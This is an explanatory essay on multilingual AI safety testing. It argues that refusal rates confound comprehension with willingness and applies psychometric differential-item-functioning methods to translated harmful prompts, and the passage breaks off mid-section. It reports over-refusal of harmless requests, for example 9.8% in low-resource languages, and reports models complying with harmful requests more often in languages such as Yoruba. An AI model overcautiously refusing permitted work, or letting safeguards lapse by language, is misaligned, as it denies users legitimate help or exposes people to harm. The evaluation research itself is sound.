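# Telling inability from unwillingness when AI safety tests cross languages

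## Why a refusal rate cannot tell inability from unwillingness

A multilingual safety test measures how a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, responds to harmful requests in several languages. Developers train these models, mostly in English, to decline such requests. Since 2023 researchers have repeatedly reported that the models decline less often in other languages, especially low-resource languages such as Igbo and Javanese, which have little text available for training. The usual summary figure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

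The gap varies a good deal between studies. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three fairly small open models in 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Yoruba. A joint government exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English.

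A model that refuses less in Yoruba may be more willing to help with harm in Yoruba, or it may have failed to understand the request and replied with something useless, which does not count as a refusal. Nobody can tell from the refusal rate alone how often each happened. There is little research that might settle the question, because most safety work covers only English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from computational linguistics venues and found that English-only safety papers outnumbered those covering other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much coverage as English.

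### How the test works

Researchers write a list of harmful prompts in English, or take one from an existing benchmark (a standard test set that many groups share), and translate it. For example, in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate the English set Do-Not-Answer into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the output. Translation alone can change the score. Yong and colleagues warn that machine translation often loses harms specific to a culture. Most tests translate the whole prompt, but in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated one part at a time, either the words that ask for something or the words that name the harmful act, and left the rest in English. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage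 points depending on which part was in Spanish. Three other models showed much smaller differences.

The model under test then responds to every prompt, sometimes more than once, because whether it refuses can vary by chance. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 61 model configurations.

Finally, a judge, normally another language model, labels the answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score each answer from 5 (a safe refusal) down to 1 (an unsafe response). They counted 4 and 5 as safe and 1 to 3 as unsafe, and treated a 0, for an invalid or missing answer, as missing data. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 audited examples. When it disagreed, it tended to label an answer a refusal when people had not.

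Some answers are neither refusals nor harmful help. A model may wander off topic, loop on one phrase, or answer a different question. In a refusal rate, such a deflection counts against the model, because it did not refuse. In an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, the same deflection counts in the model's favour. So a model with a poor grasp of Lao can look unsafe by its refusal rate and safe by its attack success rate, on identical answers. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) warn in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* that measuring only harmfulness, as an attack success rate does, may overstate safety in languages that models understand or write poorly.

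### Competence and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the underlying distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do.

For a safety test, competence in a language includes both comprehension, which is understanding what the request asks for, and production, which is writing a usable answer in the required language. A model can have one without the other. It might understand a request in Igbo but write Igbo too badly for the answer to be useful, or it might misunderstand the request and write fluent Igbo about something else.

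Propensity, or willingness, is how a model tends to respond to a harmful request *that it has understood*. If the model misread the request, its reply is not evidence of how it treats requests of that kind.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account a refusal is poor evidence about ability, since a model that refuses has not tried and might or might not have succeeded. In tests across languages the mistake tends to be the reverse, with a conclusion about willingness drawn from a failed attempt. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, find the same problem in propensity tests generally, which conflate propensity with capability whenever the test situations vary in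 difficulty. Translating a prompt into a low-resource language changes its difficulty a great deal.

Crossing comprehension with refusal gives four combinations:

| | Refused | Not refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | Informed refusal | Harmful help, or a failed attempt at it |
| **Not understood** | Blind refusal | Deflection |

The refusal rate adds up the left-hand column. A model could easily produce a blind refusal by reacting to a single alarming word, or by giving a stock apology to any text it cannot parse. There is some indirect evidence that models refuse requests that contain nothing harmful. In *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical question answering, GPT-4o explicitly declined 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English. Those rates are low, and company policy may explain part of them. Aziz and colleagues found a higher refusal rate,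 9.8%, for harmless prompts in the low-resource languages they tested. Not all of those refusals are blind, since a model can understand a harmless request and still be overcautious, but some may be.

### One score, many models

Let *c* be the share of harmful requests that a model understands, *w* the rate at which it refuses those, and *g* the rate of blind refusal, meaning the rate at which it refuses the requests it did not understand. The refusal rate *R* is then

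R = c·w + (1 − c)·g

This equation is true by definition for any model in any language, as long as comprehension is yes-or-no. But the test gives only one number, which isn't enough to solve for the three unknowns on the right-hand side.

Suppose a model refuses 88% of harmful requests in English and 44% in some language L, close to the averages Aziz and colleagues measured. Suppose also that it understands everything in English and never refuses a request it doesn't understand, so *g* = 0. If it understands everything in L as well, then *c* = 1 and *w* = 44%. The model is then far more willing in L, because it complies with 56% of the harmful requests it understands, compared with 12% in English. But if it understands only half of the requests in L, then 0.44 = 0.5 × *w*, and *w* = 88%. The model is then as unwilling in L as in English, and the whole fall in the refusal rate comes from requests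 it failed to understand. If it understood only 44% of the requests in L, the same refusal rate would mean that it refuses every harmful request it understands.

Allowing for blind refusal makes *w* even less certain. With *c* fixed at 0.5, a blind refusal rate of 10% brings *w* down to 78%, and a rate of 44% brings it down to 44%. So even a perfect measurement of comprehension does not always determine willingness, though it narrows the range much more when comprehension is high. At *c* = 0.9, *w* must lie between 38% and 49%, whatever the value of *g*.

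If the translator garbled the prompt and a native speaker would not understand it either, *c* falls for a reason unrelated to the model. The requests a model understands in L are also probably the simpler ones, so *w* in L and *w* in English are measured on different sets of requests. The two values can then differ just because the model refuses simple requests more or less often than complicated ones in every language.

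### The harm rate does not settle it

The obvious next step is to look at how much harm the model actually produced. That takes more than willingness, since the model also has to understand the request and write something usable. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is usable, given that the model understood the request and did not refuse. The harm rate *H*, which is the attack success rate under another name, is

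H = c·(1 − w)·q

provided that a misunderstood request never gets a harmful answer by accident. Two invented models show how little this adds. Neither of them refuses blindly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood (*c*) | 50% | 100% |
| Refusal of understood requests (*w*) | 88% | 44% |
| Usable answers (*q*) | 90% | 10% |
| Refusal rate (*R*) | 44% | 44% |
| Harm rate (*H*) | 5.4% | 5.6% |
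| Neither refusal nor harm | 50.6% | 50.4% |

Model A writes L well but misunderstands half of the requests and is unwilling to help. Model B understands every request and is willing to help more often than not, but can barely write L. Their scores would be too close for a test of realistic size to tell them apart. Giving the judge a third label, for answers that are neither refusals nor harmful, would not help, because about half of each model's answers would get it. Nearly all of those answers are misunderstandings for Model A, and all are failed attempts to help for Model B. The harm rate also seems less reliable than the refusal rate. In a small audit of 185 responses by Zhou and colleagues, two automatic judges agreed with people more closely on refusal than on unsafe compliance.

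A measurement taken outside the harmful answers would separate the models. One option is a comprehension probe, a separate test of whether the model understood the request, which would give about 50% for Model A and 100% for Model B. Another is a benign control, a harmless request matched to the harmful one. If the model never refuses harmless requests, and understands and answers them exactly as well as harmful ones, its share of usable answers on the controls is *c·q*, or 45% for Model A and 10% for Model B. Dividing the harm rate by that share gives the correct value of 1 − *w*, which is 12% for Model A and 56% for Model B. These are strong conditions. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests, which violate the first condition, and matching prompts cannot guarantee the second.

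### Remedies and forecasts

The two models need different fixes. Model B needs safety training that pairs harmful requests in L with refusals. That training would be largely wasted on Model A, which already refuses at the English rate when it understands a request but lacks knowledge of L. Better coverage of L in the general training text could raise Model A's refusal rate from 44% to 88% without any safety work. It would also double the harm rate, from 5.4% to 10.8%, because the model would understand twice as many requests and still answer 12% of them.

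If the next version of each model understands every request in L and writes usable answers 90% of the time, with willingness unchanged, Model A's successor has a harm rate of 10.8% and Model B's has a harm rate of 50.4%. Model B's successor has nine times the harm rate of its predecessor, but the same refusal rate. Both original models had a refusal rate of 44% and a harm rate of about 5%, so no one could have predicted this difference from those rates alone.

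Holding *w* fixed is a big assumption, because a model that learns L better may also carry over more of its English safety training. But developers have not always extended language support and safety training together. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published system reports in 2025. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Fluency could therefore improve faster than refusal, which makes Model B the case to worry about.

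### Latent traits and item response models

A single answer does not reveal comprehension or willingness. Psychometrics, the science of testing people, has long treated such properties, including ability, as latent traits, which a tester infers from many answers and never observes directly. The standard tool is an item response model, a formula that gives the probability of a response from the test-taker's latent trait and the item's difficulty. An item is one question, which in a multilingual safety test is usually one harmful prompt in one language.

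The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, is

P(refusal) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's trait and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability of refusal is one half. A model with θ = 2 facing an item with *b* = 0 refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. If translation into L raises the difficulty to 2.24, the probability drops to 0.44, which reproduces the gap in the invented example. But the formula uses only the difference θ − *b*, so a trait that fell by 2.24 with the difficulty unchanged would also give 0.44. The formula also has no term for comprehension. Fitted to refusals alone, it only expresses the gap in different units. Separating the part due to inability from the part due to unwillingness requires more terms and more data.

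The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination *a* for each item, which sets how sharply the item separates test-takers just above its difficulty from those just below:

P(refusal) = σ(a(θ − b))

With θ − *b* = 2 as before, an item with *a* = 0.5 gives a probability of 0.73 and one with *a* = 2 gives 0.98. Safety items seem to need this extra discrimination parameter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted models that include it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter version on all eight. Comparing languages with either version also requires measurement invariance, which means that items relate to the trait in the same way in each language. An item that breaks this condition shows differential item functioning.

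Nothing in a safety test determines the correct answer the way arithmetic does in a maths exam, so researchers who borrow these formulas put refusal, or more broadly the safe response, in its place. That choice determines what the measured trait means. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes its estimates as summaries of safety-aligned behaviour, not of correctness against a ground truth. One of its six benchmarks consists of multiple-choice questions on weapons-relevant biology and counts a correct answer as *unsafe*. A model that knows no biology therefore scores as very safe, so inability is mistaken for good behaviour even in English, before any translation.

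Refusal has a milder form of the same problem. A model that refused every request, whether or not it understood it, would get the highest possible θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high estimates on two large tests of harmful requests tended to have low estimates on a test of harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. They therefore call the underlying factor "refusal strictness" rather than safety. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that a curve that always rises is the wrong shape for many propensities, for which too much can be as bad as too little. They replace it with the product of a rising and a falling logistic curve, which peaks inside an ideal band and reduces to the two-parameter model as the band's upper limit goes to infinity. The rising curve seems defensible for a test of harmful requests alone, but not for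 one that also includes harmless requests.

Refusals also may not reflect a single trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) separates the data (which items each model passed), the claim (that a higher scorer refuses harmful requests more consistently) and the warrant that connects them (that a single trait drives the answers). It tests the warrant on HarmBench, an English benchmark, with 81 models and 398 items, by comparing how well different item response models predict held-out answers. Prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.470 for the one-trait, two-parameter model, 0.322 for a more flexible one-trait model, and 0.258 for a model with three separate traits, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. A single refusal score (θ) therefore already combined different traits in English,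 and in a translated test it also reflects uneven comprehension.

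## Translated exams for people: testing whether questions stay equivalent

Exam boards faced this problem long before AI safety testers did. When Russian speakers do worse than Hebrew speakers on a translated question, they may know less, or the question may have become harder in Russian. Psychometricians have several ways to check this for each question, and the same calculations work equally well when the answer is a refusal. But these methods all compare questions with one another, so they have trouble detecting a disadvantage that affects every question, as poor comprehension of a language may well do.

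### The Israeli entrance test in Hebrew and Russian

Applicants to Israeli universities take the Psychometric Entrance Test, which covers verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning and English. Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation develops the test in Hebrew and adapts it into six other languages, including Arabic and Russian. In *Translatability of test items and challenges in scoring and equating adapted tests* (2020), an interview for the translation firm cApStAn, the institute's director of scoring, Avi Allalouf, says it does this because people who take a test in a second language cannot always follow the questions, so they cannot show what they know.

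In *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items*, Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci (1999) compared Hebrew and Russian speakers' answers to the same verbal items. They found that 34% of the items showed differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that language affected the chance of a correct answer even among people of similar verbal ability. DIF was most common in analogies (65%), followed by sentence completions (45%). The remaining items, which tested logic and reading comprehension, must together have had a rate below 34%.

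Translators and subject specialists who knew both languages then went through the flagged items, looking for reasons. *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments* (Badham, Oliveri and Sireci, 2025), a review of research on multilingual exams, summarises the four they found. A word might be more familiar in one language than in the other, the translation might have changed the item's content or its format, or the subject might matter more in one culture. Even a correct translation can change how difficult a word is. The word for "crescent" is common in French, because of the pastry, and in Arabic, because the crescent is a symbol of Islam, but less common in English.

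Allalouf thinks length explains much of the difference between item types. A multiple-choice analogy has only about ten words, so one word that is harder in Russian can change the whole item, whereas a long reading passage gives the reader plenty of context. Sentence completions are harder to keep equivalent because the translator usually has to rearrange the sentence. Many harmful prompts in safety benchmarks are only a sentence long, so they are presumably more like analogies than reading passages.

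Knowing why an item shows DIF helps in repairing it, but doesn't guarantee success. Allalouf (2018), in *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items*, describes how a panel of translators and researchers rewrote 37 of the flagged Russian items and tried them on new examinees. DIF shrank in 27 items, significantly in 12 of those, and grew in eight. The institute has stopped translating analogies and writes separate ones in each language.

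### Mantel–Haenszel, step by step

Comparing the two groups' success rates on an item isn't enough to find DIF. Suppose that 40% of lenient models, 60% of middling models and 90% of strict models refuse a harmful prompt, whether it is in English or in another language, L. If the English test includes 20 models of each kind, but the test in L includes 40 lenient, 10 middling and 10 strict models, the refusal rate is 63% in English and 52% in L. The gap comes entirely from the choice of models, because the prompt works identically in both languages.

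To get rid of gaps like this, testers compare only test-takers who have similar scores on the test as a whole. A standard way to do so is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which two statisticians published in a cancer journal in 1959 and which Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test items. In a safety test, the overall score would be the number of prompts that a model refuses. The tester sorts the models into bands by that score and then, within each band, counts refusals of the one prompt under study. These invented figures have 20 models per language in each band:

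| Score band | English: refused / did not | L: refused / did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 / 12 | 4 / 16 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 12 / 8 | 7 / 13 | 2.79 |
| High | 18 / 2 | 14 / 6 | 3.86 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of refusal in English by the odds in L. In the low band, for example, it is (8/12) / (4/16) = 2.67. A common odds ratio, α, then combines the bands:

α = Σ(A·D / N) / Σ(B·C / N)

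A and B count the models that refused and did not refuse in English, C and D are the same counts for L, and N is the number of models in the band, which is always 40. The top of the fraction is (8·16 + 12·13 + 18·6) / 40 = 9.8. The bottom is (12·4 + 8·7 + 2·14) / 40 = 3.3, so α = 2.97. Among models that refuse about equally often overall, the odds of refusing this prompt are about three times as high in English as in L.

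The American testing company ETS converts α to a scale it calls delta:

delta = −2.35 · ln(α) = −2.56

A negative delta on an exam means the item is harder for the second group than that group's overall scores would suggest. Here it means the prompt gets fewer refusals in L than the overall refusal rate in L would suggest. ETS treats an absolute value of 1.5 or more as large.

The effect is large, but with only 60 models per language, chance could account for a good part of it. If language made no difference within the bands, we would expect 31.5 refusals in English. The actual number is 38. The Mantel–Haenszel chi-square, which measures how surprising that gap is, is 5.67, above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84 but below the 1% threshold of 6.63. ETS also requires evidence that the true size of delta exceeds 1 before it puts an item in its worst category. With a standard error of about 1.0,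 this prompt narrowly misses that requirement. Sample size is likely to be a problem in practice too, since even the large study by Zhang and colleagues had only 61 model configurations.

### Logistic regression and gaps that change direction

Because Mantel–Haenszel reduces each prompt to a single ratio, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that for another prompt, again with 20 models per language in each band, the low, middle and high bands give 4, 10 and 16 refusals in English and 8, 10 and 12 in L. Lenient models refuse twice as often in L as in English, and strict models refuse a quarter less often, but α is exactly 1, the value that indicates no DIF.

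DIF is uniform if an item favours the same group at every level of the trait and non-uniform if it does so only at some levels, according to the manual for Stata's *diflogistic*, a command in a statistics package. In 1990 Swaminathan and Rogers proposed a method based on logistic regression that can find both kinds. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) describes it as a generalisation of the model behind Mantel–Haenszel, which was never meant for non-uniform DIF. The equation is

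ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·X + β₂·G + β₃·X·G

where P is the probability of refusal, X is the overall score, and G is 0 for English and 1 for L. The tester fits the equation three times: with the score alone, then with the language term β₂ added, and finally with β₃ as well. If β₂ clearly improves the fit, the prompt has uniform DIF, because the language moves the odds by the same factor at every score. If β₃ improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform, because the score itself matters more in one language than in the other.

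With the three bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, the example gives a slope of 1.39 in English and 0.41 in L. β₂ is zero, and β₃, the difference between the slopes, is −0.98. Adding β₃ improves the fit by 3.87 on the chi-square scale, just enough to pass the 5% threshold, which the Mantel–Haenszel test could not reach in this example.

Poor comprehension might flatten the slope in L, since a model's reply to a misread prompt has little to do with how strict the model is. The invented figures match a case where every model understands the prompt a third of the time in L, responds as it does in English when it understands, and refuses half the time when it doesn't. In the low band, that gives ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 50% = 40%, or 8 refusals out of 20. But an ambiguous translation or uneven safety training in L could also flatten the slope, so the slope alone doesn't identify the cause.

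### Lord's chi-square

Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression both use the overall score as a stand-in for the latent trait. Lord's chi-square, which the psychometrician Frederic Lord described in 1980, instead compares the two curves that an item response model gives for the same item. The tester first fits the two-parameter logistic model to each language separately, so that each prompt has a discrimination *a* and a difficulty *b* in English and another pair in L. Each fit has its own zero and its own unit, typically set so that the average test-taker has a trait of zero. The tester therefore has to convert one set of estimates to the scale of the other, and only then asks whether *a* and *b* differ by more than their estimation errors would explain. If the errors in *a* and *b* are uncorrelated, the statistic is

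χ² = (a_E − a_L)² / (s²(a_E) + s²(a_L)) + (b_E − b_L)² / (s²(b_E) + s²(b_L))

where *s* is the standard error of each estimate. The full version also allows for correlated errors. Take a prompt with *a* = 1.2 in English and 0.9 in L, each with a standard error of 0.15, and *b* = 0 in English and 0.5 in L, each with a standard error of 0.12. The difference in discrimination contributes 2.0 and the difference in difficulty 8.7. The total of 10.7 is above the 1% threshold of 9.21.

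The conversion between scales uses the same items that are being checked for DIF. If several of them have it, they distort the common scale and can make sound items look faulty. Testers often deal with this by converting the scales, flagging items, converting again without the flagged items, and repeating until the set of flagged items stops changing.

Budgell, Raju and Quartetti (1995), in *Analysis of Differential Item Functioning in Translated Assessment Instruments*, applied both Lord's chi-square and Mantel–Haenszel to two ability tests that the Canadian government used in English and French. They drew two samples of 1,000 people for each language. Neither method flagged any items when they compared the two samples from the same language. Between languages, Lord's chi-square flagged the same five of 15 numerical items in both pairs of samples, and Mantel–Haenszel also flagged those five.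 On an 18-item reasoning test, Lord's chi-square repeatedly flagged six items, and Mantel–Haenszel flagged those six and one more.

The simpler method did about as well, which helps anyone with too few models to fit curves in each language. Around a third or more of the items had DIF, even though professional translators and bilingual psychologists had carefully prepared and piloted the test.

### Flagged items and bad translations

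Budgell and colleagues also asked three experts to rate the French wording of ten flagged items. One bilingual psychologist found problems in five and another in four, but the professional translator found all ten acceptable. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, reported a similar result for English and French versions of Canadian sixth-grade tests. Their reviewers could trace only two of seven flagged maths items, and six of 26 flagged social studies items, to differences in translation.

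Some of the unexplained items may reflect real differences in what the two groups had learned. In others the experts may have missed something, since a bilingual reader who understands a sentence easily is poorly placed to notice that it is slightly harder for everyone else. Either way, an expert's approval of a translation does not show that the item is equivalent. Having native speakers correct machine-translated prompts, as Oppong and colleagues did, removes many errors, but it doesn't show whether a prompt is as easy to understand in Twi as in English.

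### Second-language readers in international tests

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. According to the OECD, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. Researchers can use the many national versions to estimate how much equivalence a test loses when it crosses borders. *Equivalence of item difficulties across national versions of the PIRLS and PISA*, by Grisay, Gonzalez and Monseur, does this for 121 reading items in 47 versions of the 2000 PISA test. On average, an item's difficulty in one version differed from its international difficulty by 0.33 logits, the units that measure both student ability and item difficulty. A difference of that size would raise a 50% chance of answering correctly to 58%.

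Some of that is noise that would appear even without translation. To find out how much, Grisay and colleagues repeated the calculation for the states and territories of Australia, which all used the same English test, and got about 0.15. The rest comes from differences between countries, including culture and curriculum as well as language. Versions in languages outside the Indo-European family, such as Korean and Indonesian, were less equivalent, averaging 0.43 against 0.32 for the others. Poorer countries also had less equivalent versions, even after allowing for language family.

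Translation can't explain every difference in item difficulty between countries. In PIRLS, a reading test for younger children, pupils in Belize took the English version, as pupils in England and New Zealand did. But their item difficulties were 0.57 logits away from the average for English-speaking countries, while most of the other countries were at about 0.2. Grisay and colleagues suggest this may be because English is not the first language of most pupils in Belize. Singapore, where they describe the situation as somewhat similar, had the next highest figure.

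In maths, the same problem affects some items much more than others. Allalouf says in the cApStAn interview that verbal ability affects performance on maths items with a lot of text. A student who can solve an equation may fail a word problem that requires the same equation because they don't understand the story. This is the closest human parallel to a language model that misreads a harmful prompt, because in both cases the answer depends on reading comprehension as well as on what the tester wants to measure.

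A maths test usually contains some items with hardly any words, on which second-language readers should do as well as other students of equal ability. Compared with those items, the word problems are too hard for second-language readers, and a DIF analysis can flag them. A safety benchmark has no wordless items to use for comparison. Every prompt requires reading, so poor comprehension of L will tend to affect all of them, some more than others.

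Testing people in their own language may not solve the problem either. *Administration language and differential item functioning* (2000) compared results from a verbal comprehension test given to people outside its original audience, either in their non-dominant language or in a Basque translation. Both approaches produced so much differential item functioning (DIF) that neither gave valid scores.

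### Levels of measurement invariance

DIF methods look at one item at a time. Researchers can also test measurement invariance for the whole test, usually with a factor model in which each item's score is a straight-line function of the trait:

x = ν + λη + ε

Here *x* is the score on an item, such as a safety rating from 1 to 5, and η is the latent trait, like θ in item response models. The loading λ is how much *x* rises when η rises by one. The intercept ν is the expected score when η is zero, and ε is the part of the score that the trait does not explain. The loading roughly corresponds to discrimination in an item response model, and the intercept to difficulty with the sign reversed.

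The researcher fits the model to both languages together, sets more and more of the parameters equal across them, and checks when the fit becomes clearly worse.

| Level | Equal in both languages | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which trait | The general structure, but no scores |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings λ | Differences and correlations within each language |
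| Scalar | The structure, the loadings λ and the intercepts ν | Average levels of the trait |

Metric invariance would be enough to find out whether a round of safety training improved a model as much in L as in English, because a one-unit change means the same in both languages. Concluding that the model is less safe in L than in English requires scalar invariance. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in both languages but an intercept of 3.0 in English and 2.6 in L. A model with η = 1 in both languages is expected to score 3.8 in English and 3.4 in L. Someone who wrongly assumed equal intercepts would solve 3.4 = 3.0 + 0.8η and report that η is 0.5 in L, when it is actually 1.

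Badham and colleagues write that real tests rarely meet the requirement of exactly equal parameters. The usual compromise is partial invariance, in which items that don't fit get their own parameters in the language concerned and the others stay equal. PISA does this within its item response model. In the 2022 round, according to the OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*, 115 of 125 combinations of country and language could use the international parameters for more than 85% of their maths items. The worst case was reading in Viet Nam, where 34 of 87 items needed their own parameters and the OECD concluded that it could not establish a strong link to the international scale. Items with their own parameters still help to rank Vietnamese students against one another, but they don't help to compare those students with students elsewhere.

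### When every item shifts together

Partial invariance works if most of the items are sound and a few are not. It is no help if the whole test has become harder. Since only the difference between trait and difficulty counts, adding the same constant *k* to the difficulty of every item and to the trait of every test-taker in the group changes nothing:

σ(a((θ + k) − (b + k))) = σ(a(θ − b))

So a drop that affects all items has the same two explanations as a drop on a single item. Suppose a model has θ = 1.5 in English and three prompts each have *a* = 1. In L, either every prompt is harder by 1, perhaps because the model reads L badly, or the prompts are equally hard and the model's inclination to refuse has dropped by 1.

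| Difficulty in English | Refusal in English | Refusal in L, if each prompt is harder by 1 | Refusal in L, if θ is lower by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| 0 | 82% | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 38% |

The last two columns are identical, and would still be identical with a thousand models and a thousand prompts.

The shared handicap affects every method described so far. In Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression, it lowers the overall scores in L together with the answers to each prompt. A model that belongs in the high band in English may therefore fall in the middle band in L, where its answers look normal. Lord's chi-square requires a common scale, and converting to it absorbs the shift. Grisay and colleagues centred the difficulties in each national version on zero before comparing them, so their 0.33 logits consist only of differences between items. If reading in Korean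 made all items harder by the same amount, their figures would not show it. A test of scalar invariance can also fail to detect the handicap. If each intercept drops in proportion to the item's loading, a statistical model with equal intercepts and a lower average trait fits perfectly.

DIF analysis detects an item that has shifted *relative to the others*. In a safety test, it could find a prompt with a mistranslated verb or an unusually obscure word. It would mostly miss a general loss of comprehension, which would then look like a lower willingness to refuse.

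To choose between the explanations, testers rely on anchor items, which they assume are equally difficult in both languages. Anchors set the scale, so the measured difference between groups depends on which items testers choose. For example, a model might be equally willing in both languages, while L makes three prompts harder by 1, 1 and 2. If the first two prompts are the anchors, the third appears 1 too hard and willingness appears to have dropped by 1. If the third is the anchor, the first two appear 1 too easy and willingness appears to have dropped by 2. Both accounts are wrong about willingness, but they predict the same answers as the true one.

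Testers also cannot use the data to prove that their anchors are sound. They normally choose items that a DIF analysis did not flag, a justification that Badham and colleagues, following earlier work, call "somewhat circular". The analysis already assumes that no bias is common to all items. The Israeli test requires the difficulties of its anchor items to correlate above 0.80 between languages. This is a reasonable safeguard against odd items, but adding a constant to every difficulty in one language does not change the correlation, so it could be perfect even if every anchor were a full logit harder in Russian.

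The choice of anchors can matter a good deal. Badham and colleagues describe a study in which Rapp and Allalouf compared the error from linking two forms of the Israeli verbal test within one language with the error from linking them across languages. In the first language they examined, the error across languages was about ten times as large. Dropping every suspicious item may not help, because it can leave an anchor that is too short or no longer represents what the test covers. Choosing anchors is even harder for harmful prompts, because nobody has a set of prompts known to be equally clear in every language.

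### Test-takers who can sit every version

If the same people take the test in both languages, differences between two groups aren't a concern. Badham and colleagues report that Ong and Sireci did this with a 40-item maths test for ninth-graders. Bilingual students took it in English and in Malay, in varied order to balance practice effects. Seven items showed differential item functioning (DIF). The two versions differed in difficulty by two points when the anchor included those items, and by one point when it didn't.

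This design assumes that a student knows the same amount of maths in English as in Malay, which is reasonable at least if the student reads both equally well. That fixes θ, so a difference in the total score must come from the test. But few people are fully bilingual, and those who are may not resemble everybody else, so exam boards seldom use the design on a large scale.

Language models fit it much better in some respects. The same model can take a test in 50 languages, and a fresh session for each prompt means that it has no memory of having seen the prompt in English. No one has to wonder whether the models tested in Yoruba were a weaker group than those tested in English, as they were the same models. The comparison is also more precise, because one can look at the change within each model. (This needs a version of the statistics for paired data. The Mantel–Haenszel calculation above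 treats the two groups as separate samples.)

But AI safety testers cannot make the assumption that fixed the scale for the Malay students. Models do not read all languages equally well, and the tester is trying to find out whether a model is equally willing to refuse in English and in L. A tester who assumed equal willingness would attribute the whole gap to comprehension or translation, while one who assumed that the prompts were equally difficult would attribute it all to willingness.

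If many models take every version, the tester can also see how the gap varies from model to model. A large gap for models that are poor at L and almost none for models that are good at it would suggest that poor comprehension is the cause. This evidence would not be conclusive, because developers who put effort into a language may also do more safety training in it. The tester would also need comprehension probes to know which models are good at L.

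## Translated maths and knowledge tests for language models

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about a hundred models the same maths and knowledge questions in up to 11 languages. The questions contain nothing harmful to refuse, so if one works differently in Swahili than in English, the reason should be the translation, the scoring or the models' competence, not their willingness to answer.

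### Design

The maths questions come from MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school word problems in English, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The knowledge questions, 400 in each of seven languages, come from Global MMLU, a translated set of multiple-choice exam questions. Dhar and colleagues ran 102 models on MGSM and 103 on Global MMLU and marked each of the 568,900 answers right or wrong. They chose high-ranking open models from a public leaderboard, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size).

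They then fitted item response models to each language separately, and for Global MMLU also to each of six subject areas, so nothing forced a question to be equally difficult in two languages. Besides the one- and two-parameter models, they used a three-parameter model, which adds a guessing parameter *c*:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

Here *c* is the chance that a model with almost no ability still gets the question right. Random guessing among four options gives *c* = 0.25, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. In MGSM the model has to write a number, so lucky guesses should be rare.

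### What survives translation

To see whether questions keep their order of difficulty, Dhar and colleagues used Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between several rankings. One ranks the questions in each language and adds up each question's ranks. If the languages agree, the totals are far apart, and if they don't, the totals bunch together. With *m* languages and *n* questions,

W = 12·S / (m²·(n³ − n))

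where S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. Suppose three languages rank four questions 1, 2, 3, 4, then 1, 3, 2, 4, and then 2, 1, 3, 4. The totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12, which gives S = 35 and W = 0.78. Perfect agreement would give 1.

On MGSM, W was 0.544 for difficulty but only 0.185 for discrimination. Unrelated rankings in 11 languages would give about 0.09 on average, so 0.185 is not much better than chance. The average correlation between two languages' rankings, which equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), is easier to interpret:

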